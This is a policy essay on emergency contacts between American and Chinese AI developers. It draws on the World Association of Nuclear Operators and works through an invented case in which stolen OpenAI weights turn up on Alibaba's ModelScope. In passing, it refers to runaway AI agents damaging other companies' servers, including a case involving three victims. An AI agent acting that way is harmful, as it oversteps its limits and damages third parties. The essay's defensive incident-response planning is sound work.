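On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms sounded at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Staff first looked for a leak at their own plant, but the radiation had come from Chernobyl, more than a thousand kilometres away in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none until it made a brief public announcement that evening.

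The Soviet authorities had also kept secrets from their own engineers. In 1975 an accident at a reactor near Leningrad revealed some of the dangers of the basic design it shared with Chernobyl's, but operators at other plants did not receive a full account. Because of Chernobyl, many power companies decided that they needed to hear about one another's failures, including across the Cold War divide.

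After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear companies formed an institute to check one another's plants. Walter Marshall, who ran the state-owned electricity generator in England and Wales, later led the effort to create the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in Moscow in May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell. Nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant now belongs to WANO, including the American and Chinese ones.

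WANO's original regional centres are in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, and an office in London coordinates them. WANO later added an office in Shanghai. Operators did not have to join the nearest centre. Several European companies with Soviet-designed reactors joined the Moscow centre, where they could learn from others with the same equipment, and China's Daya Bay plant, which uses French reactors, joined the Paris centre. Member companies lend engineers to WANO for a few years at a time, so the person handling a report has usually worked at a plant.

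When something goes wrong at a plant, even if it releases no radiation, the plant sends WANO a report. Other members can read the report but may not publish it. WANO looks for patterns across reports and circulates its own analyses of the most important cases. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. WANO sent members an analysis and recommendations the next year, which was soon enough to prevent a similar failure elsewhere but too late to help anyone respond to an emergency in progress.

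WANO also organises peer reviews. Engineers from other companies spend two or three weeks at a plant, watching people work, inspecting equipment and interviewing staff, then give their findings to the plant's management in confidence. The first took place in Hungary in 1992. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, WANO decided that each plant should have one at least every four years. Reviewers also check whether the plant has acted on earlier warnings, which gives managers a reason to read them.

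Confidentiality encourages candour but can hide a member's failure to listen. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima, was a WANO member in 2002, when it admitted to falsifying inspection records and hiding cracks in its reactors for years. The following year WANO's chairman, Hajimu Maeda, warned members about overconfidence and a loss of interest in learning from others. Before 2011, WANO's reviews concentrated on how companies ran their plants rather than on the plants' design, so they were poorly suited to finding that TEPCO's sea wall was too low.

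### What WANO does in an emergency

For its first two decades, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) mainly worked to prevent accidents. Governments exchanged official accident warnings under a 1986 treaty administered by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Fukushima accident showed that prevention was not enough. WANO's members met in Shenzhen in October 2011 and agreed to extend its work to emergency preparedness and to develop a common way of responding to serious events.

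An operator in trouble can now inform its regional centre, which passes the facts to other members and helps find engineers or equipment. WANO does not take over the damaged plant, and its staff cannot give orders there. In 2013 operators in WANO's Moscow region also set up a crisis centre for plants with Soviet-designed pressurised-water reactors. The Russian operator, Rosenergoatom, hosts the centre and staffs it around the clock.

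This arrangement is the closest thing WANO has to an AI duty desk. A plant in Finland or Slovakia could contact people who understood its type of reactor without going through diplomats. The arrangement also depended on a Russian state-owned company. After Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, its operator, Energoatom, could hardly treat a desk in Moscow as neutral.

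Energoatom moved to WANO's Paris centre. WANO kept both Energoatom and the Russian operator as members, whereas FIRST had suspended its Russian teams. This was possible partly because a WANO member that no longer trusted one centre could use another. AI companies could copy that arrangement with little effort by naming a backup contact in a third country such as Singapore, though the backup would still need the authority to reach the engineers at headquarters.

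American nuclear export rules also make an exception for emergencies. If an imminent radiological emergency threatens people outside a foreign civilian plant, an American company may offer technical help if it notifies the Energy Department in advance and the department does not object within 48 hours. A 48-hour wait could be too slow for a runaway agent, but the exception shows that the US government has been willing to decide before an accident how American engineers may help a foreign reactor. The same kind of permission would help with Z.ai.

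### What is different about AI companies

Nuclear operators can be open with one another because they seldom compete. A power company in Japan and another in Georgia have different customers. Operators also share the political consequences of an accident, as when Germany shut eight reactors within months of Fukushima. An operator that tells another about a faulty valve is therefore partly protecting its own plants.

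American AI developers share some of that exposure, since the FTC is investigating several of them. American and Chinese developers share less of it. If an OpenAI agent damaged a hospital in Shanghai, Alibaba might face stricter rules, but it might also win customers who no longer trusted American models.

Competition alone need not stop companies from talking to each other. Cisco and Huawei sold similar equipment to the same telephone companies, yet both belonged to FIRST until export rules prevented it. Their security teams mostly discussed attackers hostile to both companies, whereas in a call about a runaway agent, the attacker would be the caller's own software.

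Network faults also give both sides a reason to act. A company that accidentally attracts another network's traffic may overload its own lines, so its engineers usually want the fault fixed as much as the victim does. By contrast, an AI developer can stop its runaway agent and keep quiet if the victim has not noticed, as two of the three victims in Anthropic's case had not. If a model leaks, the developer badly wants the copies removed, but a Chinese company that finds one on its servers may prefer to study it.

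Any bargain would therefore have to extend over several incidents. Alibaba might help OpenAI this year because it expects to need help next year. Mathew and Cheshire found in *The New Cartographers* that relationships and reputations among network administrators help keep the internet stable without formal governance. In a talk described by the UC San Diego Design Lab, Ashwin Mathew argued that the internet's reliance on trust is unusual even compared with shipping, airlines and telephones, which depend mainly on governments and markets. American and Chinese AI engineers have far fewer everyday dealings than network administrators do, so their companies should not assume that exchanging contact numbers will create trust.

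Secrecy limits how closely AI companies can follow the example of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). A report on a cracked pipe gives another power company little commercial advantage, but a full account of a runaway AI agent could reveal what an unreleased model can do and how its developer trains it. It is hard to imagine OpenAI hosting Alibaba engineers at its research offices for two weeks. The companies could more easily exchange a short warning during an incident and, months later, an account of the human mistakes with the technical details removed.

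The victim also has to work out whom to call. INOC-DBA made this easy because each network's identifying number was also its telephone number. An agent's internet address, however, may lead only to the cloud company whose machine it rented, and the agent may have moved to another machine since. Hugging Face was lucky to find the name of an OpenAI server. Developers could register the addresses they use for testing, but this would reveal some of their infrastructure and would not cover machines that an agent had broken into.

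There are only about ten leading AI developers, so it is practical to ask them all at once, which it would not be with three thousand internet providers. A group that small could also test every phone each month and immediately notice if one no longer rang.

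## A stolen model: one call worked from start to finish

A hypothetical case shows what has to happen after an emergency call is answered. Criminals steal the weights of an unreleased OpenAI model, and a copy appears on ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting platform. The two companies have already exchanged emergency contacts and agreed on a message form. Theft by criminals would be a sensible subject for a first agreement, since neither government wants criminals to have such a model. After the May 2026 summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

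### How fast earlier leaks spread

Meta announced its LLaMA language model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers. A week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link led to a torrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Users promptly put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face too, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. CyberScoop reported that the model was easy to download through various torrents.

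Three days after the link appeared, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the model, and Hugging Face did so. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also cautioned users against uploading the weights, Vice reported. Meta did not send GitHub a notice about a program that downloaded the model until 17 days after the link appeared. In the notice, Meta (2023) named one repository and said that most or all of the copies users had made of it also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub acted the next day against the whole network of 403 repositories, but this did not affect the torrents.

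In late January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, soon confirmed that it was an old model of his company's. VentureBeat quotes his explanation that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked it. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mensch didn't ask for the model's removal, but joked that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. The copy was quantised, which means that shorter numbers had replaced the original weights to make the model smaller. This changes the files, so a digital fingerprint of the original would not have matched them.

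Even a few hours can be too long. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and withdrew it the same day because they had missed a required safety test. By then several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it elsewhere. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet.

A brief search found no report of stolen frontier weights from 2025 or 2026, though a victim may have kept quiet or failed to notice. Anthropic twice exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, first in February 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That March, it had to resubmit a takedown notice to GitHub, which had asked for changes to the first (Anthropic, 2025). The second exposure, in March 2026, involved about 500,000 lines of code. Copies spread across GitHub within hours, according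 to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic sent more than 8,100 takedown requests, then cut them to just under a hundred, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. A version rewritten in another programming language stayed online.

In April 2026, members of a private online group gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they used the login of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. They got in on the day Anthropic announced the model and had used it regularly since, according to a source cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). There is no sign that they obtained the weights. Separately, thieves collected customers'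 prompts for months from three companies that run AI models for others (The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026)). A developer may therefore learn of a theft late and from someone else.

### Detection and the decision to call

At 10 a.m. in San Francisco on Friday 15 January 2027, an outside researcher emails OpenAI a link to a ModelScope page. Somebody has uploaded a model there under an invented name, and it performs suspiciously well. It is 2 a.m. on Saturday in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters.

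OpenAI's security duty officer starts with the list of files. Hosting platforms often display a fingerprint for each large file, so she can check the fingerprints against OpenAI's records without downloading anything. By 10:20 she has matched all 40 files. If the thieves had quantised the model, none would match, and somebody would have to download it and test its answers.

The size of the model gives her some time. Suppose the files add up to one terabyte. Downloading them all takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, and most of a day at a tenth of that speed. Because the page went up at 6 a.m., many people are still partway through.

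At 10:25 she brings in a safety researcher, a lawyer and an executive. The researcher has to judge what the model could do without its safeguards, because anyone with the weights can bypass them, as Justin Cappos of New York University points out in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The researcher thinks the model could help moderately skilled criminals break into poorly defended companies, but sees no immediate threat to life.

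The lawyer checks that the message fits the form she approved in the autumn, and the executive authorises the call at 10:40. Without that form, the lawyer would have had to start with export controls, and the meeting could easily have lasted until evening.

### Proof of identity

A familiar voice proves little now that software can imitate one. The two companies therefore use a telephone call and a signed message together:

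1. At 10:45 OpenAI's duty officer rings Alibaba's duty desk and says only that a message is coming.
2. She sends the message with a digital signature, which requires OpenAI's secret key.
3. Alibaba's duty officer checks the signature with the matching public key, which the companies exchanged in person when they set up the contact.
4. He rings OpenAI back on the number in his own records, ignoring any number in the message, and asks for the reference number.

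To impersonate OpenAI, a thief would need both the key used to sign the message and control of OpenAI's telephone line. OpenAI keeps the key on a separate device because the people who stole the weights may still be inside its network. An interpreter joins the return call to translate the follow-up questions, which, unlike the form, are not already written in both languages. By 10:55 each officer is satisfied that the other is genuine.

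### The message

GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* asks for complaints to be as specific as possible, and the same advice suits an emergency message. OpenAI's message is more useful to an engineer than Meta's 2023 notice, which dealt mainly with Meta's rights and gave GitHub one location and no fingerprints for finding other copies.

| Field | What OpenAI writes | What it leaves out |
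|---|---|---|
| Reference | OAI-007, sent at 10:45 on 15 January, San Francisco time | Names of staff |
| Event | The weights of one of our models are on your platform without our permission. We have not released this model. | The model's name and planned launch date |
| Location | Address of the ModelScope page, online since about 6 a.m. our time | How the thieves got in, and whom OpenAI suspects |
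| How to recognise it | Sizes and fingerprints of 40 files, attached | The model's design and how OpenAI trained it |
| Status | Anyone can still download the files. Altered copies may exist. | Estimates of the financial loss |
| Danger | Serious. The model could help criminals attack computer networks. We know of no misuse so far. | Test results and examples of attacks |
| Request | Please stop downloads, keep the upload and download records, and search your storage for the same files. Please do not run or copy them. | Demands for compensation or punishment |
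| Reply | Please acknowledge within 15 minutes and tell us within an hour whether you will act. | Legal threats |
| Others informed | CAISI has this message. You may give it to your authorities. | What OpenAI has told the police |

The most important omission is how the break-in happened. OpenAI doesn't yet know, and a guess might reveal a flaw the company hasn't fixed. Leaving out the model's name protects much less, because anybody who tries the model may soon recognise who made it.

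"Serious" is a weak description unless both companies mean the same thing by it. Zhang and colleagues describe a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. OpenAI and Alibaba could put one of these colours on the form if they had already agreed which abilities crossed each line. Their safety researchers would need several meetings to agree on that, so they probably couldn't do it during a call at 3 a.m.

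### The reply and the removal of copies

At 10:58 Alibaba's duty officer acknowledges the message. He compares the fingerprints with the files on the page, and at 11:20 he replies that he has suspended downloads for 24 hours and saved the records. He may do this without approval because he can easily reverse it. Deleting a customer's files is more serious, so he wakes Alibaba's lawyer, safety researcher and executive, who approve the deletion at 12:30.

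At 1 p.m. Alibaba reports that 31 accounts had finished downloading the model and another 140 had started. It has also found and removed two more copies under other names. It sends OpenAI the totals but keeps the account holders' names for the Chinese police, because giving personal data to a foreign company would raise further legal questions.

An hour later a torrent link appears on a public forum. Alibaba cannot remove it, so OpenAI turns to the other platforms where copies are starting to appear. Under the policy announced in GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, the owner normally has to investigate and name each copy. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* adds that GitHub publishes the notices it accepts and sends a link to the affected user. This is fair to users, but unlike the call to Alibaba, it would publicly confirm the theft and might lead readers to copies that are still online.

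A formal notice also depends on copyright. The owner of the repository that Meta named in 2023 objected that copyright didn't protect LLaMA. An emergency request can avoid that argument because Alibaba acts voluntarily, under its own terms of service.

By Saturday morning in San Francisco, someone has uploaded a quantised version to a third site. Its fingerprints are new, so OpenAI's safety researcher has to identify it by asking questions to which the stolen model gives unusual answers. The call got three copies removed from Alibaba's servers and interrupted 140 downloads, but it did not get the model back, and some of the people downloading it will have found the torrent. The saved records may be worth more than the removals, because they could lead investigators to the person who uploaded the files.

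All these times and totals are invented, and they assume both companies perform well. If the call had started on Monday, most of the 140 would have had their copies before Alibaba heard anything.

### Telling the governments

OpenAI copies CAISI on its message to Alibaba and reports the theft to the FBI. Alibaba's lawyer informs the CAC before dawn, in case the incident is serious enough for China's four-hour reporting deadline to apply. California law counts stolen weights as a critical incident only after someone has been hurt, so OpenAI's lawyer watches for reports of injuries.

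OpenAI may also have to inform European officials. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, according to Zhang and colleagues, and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A similar disclaimer on the form for OpenAI and Alibaba would be sensible, though it would not bind a court.

If the safety researcher had judged that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the executive would have asked CAISI to use the government channel immediately. The American and Chinese governments could then have ordered searches beyond Alibaba's own storage and warned other countries. The two duty officers would have kept working in the meantime, because neither government could have suspended the page faster than Alibaba's officer.

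### Who needs to be available

Ordinary office hours in San Francisco and Hangzhou never overlap. When it is 9 a.m. on a winter Friday in San Francisco, it is 1 a.m. on Saturday in Hangzhou. Every call therefore falls outside those hours for at least one company, and each company needs the same five roles.

| Role | What this person must be able to do | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Security duty officer | Check a caller's identity, compare files and take reversible steps such as suspending downloads | On shift at all hours |
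| Safety researcher | Judge how dangerous a model or agent is without the usual safeguards | On call, within 15 minutes |
| Lawyer | Approve anything the form doesn't cover and inform the authorities | On call, within 30 minutes |
| Interpreter | Translate technical questions and keep them confidential | On call, within 15 minutes |
| Executive | Approve lasting steps, such as deleting a customer's files | On call, with a named deputy |

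A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and about six allowing for holidays and illness. Staffing all five posts this way would take about 30 people, which no company will pay for when calls are so rare. Companies can afford one officer on shift and four people on call, particularly since large companies already have security staff working at night. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises building AI incident response on the people and procedures that companies use for other incidents.

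A company is most likely to forget the interpreter. An engineer who is investigating a theft shouldn't also have to translate a lawyer's questions, even though many Chinese engineers read English well and some American developers employ Chinese speakers. Machine translation would do as a backup if it ran on a system the intruders couldn't reach.

### What the existing addresses lack

Engineers who find a security flaw can report it to AI companies in both China and the United States. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance each run a security response centre where outside researchers can report flaws in the company's products, often for a reward. OpenAI and Anthropic have run similar reward programmes through the specialist companies Bugcrowd and HackerOne.

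These addresses are less suitable for reporting the stolen model. A customer can upload someone else's weights without exposing a flaw in ModelScope, so the security staff might pass the report to the people who handle copyright complaints. The form for reporting flaws also gives the recipient no prearranged way to confirm that the sender is OpenAI, and whoever reads the report at night may not be able to suspend a page.

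A younger company may be even harder to reach. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. Unsure whom to tell, they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. Somebody closed the database within about half an hour, but the researchers initially got no answer and could only infer that DeepSeek had acted by checking the database again. OpenAI could not check copies in Alibaba's private storage this way.

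### Staff turnover and practice

Since staff change jobs, the shared list should give roles and a phone number that reaches whoever is on duty. When an officer leaves, the company should cancel her access the same day and tell the other side if it has replaced the signing key. At least two people should be able to sign, or one resignation could disable the contact point.

Test calls should come without warning and at awkward times, including weekends and the long public holidays in both countries. The caller should record how long the other side takes to answer, verify the caller and reach someone who can suspend a page. A desk fails the test if it takes three hours to reach that person, even if it answers the call in ten seconds.

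Twice a year the companies could practise with a harmless file. OpenAI would place a large file of random numbers on ModelScope, send its fingerprint to Alibaba on the real form and ask Alibaba to find and suspend the file. Alibaba would do the same on an American platform willing to take part. Both companies would learn whether the search works and whether the form leaves out something an engineer needs, without revealing anything about a real model. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies with response playbooks, tested escalation procedures and established outside relationships are better prepared than those that improvise. The exercise would test all three with little effort.

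### When a call is worth making

OpenAI should call if the harm it expects to avoid is greater than the expected cost:

p × a × H > L + R + I

Here p is the probability that the files are OpenAI's, a is the probability that Alibaba then acts in time, and H is the harm that timely action would prevent. L and R are the expected legal and reputational losses, and I is the loss from whatever information the call gives away.

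Suppose the thieves have altered the files, so OpenAI is only 90% sure they are its own. The amounts below are invented and in millions of dollars. The last column shows how sure OpenAI would have to be for the call to be worth making.

| Situation | a | H | Expected harm avoided | L + R + I | Decision | How sure OpenAI must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 50% | 40 | 18 | 10 + 6 + 6 = 22 | Stay silent | Never sure enough |
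| Legal clearance in advance | 50% | 40 | 18 | 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 | Call | 80% |
| Clearance and routine use | 80% | 40 | 28.8 | 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 | Call | 44% |
| No preparation, but outsiders' losses count | 50% | 140 | 63 | 10 + 6 + 6 = 22 | Call | 31% |

Without preparation, OpenAI would stay silent even if it were certain, because the most it could expect to save is 20 and the call costs 22. Clearing the form with lawyers in advance lowers the legal cost enough to change the decision. It also saves time, which the table doesn't show. If the lawyers needed six hours on the day and half of the preventable harm happened in those hours, the expected benefit would fall from 18 to 9.

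Routine use makes Alibaba more likely to act, because its staff have verified OpenAI before and know what to do. It also makes a call look less like a confession, so OpenAI can reasonably call even when it is less than half sure. In a real theft, that might mean calling before the safety researcher has finished her tests.

The first three rows count only OpenAI's losses, such as customers who use the stolen copy instead of paying. A criminal could also use the model against hospitals or banks that have no connection with OpenAI. The last row adds 100 for those outsiders, which could stand for a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacks costing $100 billion. OpenAI may leave this row out because it doesn't expect to pay for that harm. The estimate is very uncertain. If the chance of such attacks were one in ten thousand, the expected harm avoided would be 22.5 and the call would barely be worthwhile.

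The gap between the company's losses and everyone else's is wider for a runaway agent. If OpenAI's agent were damaging Alibaba's servers, a warning might save OpenAI only 10 and Alibaba far more. Even with legal clearance and routine use, OpenAI would expect a warning to save it 7.2 and cost it 14, so it would keep quiet. A law or contract could correct this by making developers pay for damage that a prompt warning would have prevented. Without one, emergency contacts will probably work better for stolen models, where the caller is itself a victim.

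Nobody should be estimating these numbers at 10:30 on the day. Executives could do this calculation in advance for a few kinds of incident, including outsiders in it, and turn the results into instructions. For example, the duty officer might have to call whenever the fingerprint of an unreleased model matches a file on the other company's platform. A fixed instruction will sometimes be wrong, but it spares her from having to persuade a nervous executive.

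### How people could abuse the contact

Many false alarms would be honest mistakes. A Chinese model that learned from ChatGPT's answers may describe itself as ChatGPT, and an engineer could mistake it for a stolen copy. OpenAI should ask Alibaba to suspend a page only if fingerprints match or two people have tested the copy separately, and should label any other warning as unconfirmed. Some unconfirmed warnings will still deserve attention. DW reports that Hugging Face correctly suspected, before anyone had confirmed it, that its July intruder came from a frontier developer.

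A developer could also raise a false alarm to interrupt a rival's launch. The 24-hour limit helps, because the files come back unless OpenAI supplies evidence. Each request should also name particular files, so that nobody repeats Anthropic's mistake of blocking thousands of repositories to remove about a hundred. A dishonest caller could still spoil the first day of a launch, perhaps more than once before Alibaba stops believing it.

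An impostor would have to get past both the signature and the return call. If he did, he could get a page suspended but not deleted, because of the limits on what a duty officer may do alone. The procedure offers much less protection against an insider. It can show that a message came from OpenAI's desk, but not whether the officer who signed it was honest or acting under pressure.

A company might use the contact to try to learn secrets. Alibaba could respond to the warning with reasonable-sounding questions about how OpenAI stores its models or which tests this one had passed. A list of approved answers makes it easier for the duty officer to refuse, and a written record lets her managers notice if the questions go further each time. Even a refusal can reveal something. If OpenAI answers a question about one model but declines the same question about another, Alibaba may guess that the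 second is more important.

The abuse that OpenAI would fear most requires no deception, because OpenAI's message tells a competitor that a valuable model has been stolen and exactly where to find it. Alibaba's engineers could remove the public page and keep a copy to study, or officials who received the message could ask for one. OpenAI asks Alibaba not to run or copy the files, but it would have only Alibaba's promise. Alibaba could limit access to two named officers and give OpenAI a log of what they did, but OpenAI could not check whether the log was complete.

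This matters less here, because the page was already public and Alibaba could have found it, than it would if the thieves had put the files in a private storage account, where Alibaba might learn of them only from the warning. Platforms already block known child-abuse images by comparing the fingerprints of uploaded files with a list, and Alibaba could accept fingerprints of unreleased models for the same purpose. Its software would then reject matching files without OpenAI having to say that anything had gone wrong. OpenAI would reveal only how many unreleased files there are. But the thieves could get past the list by changing the files slightly, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether to tell Alibaba what to look for.
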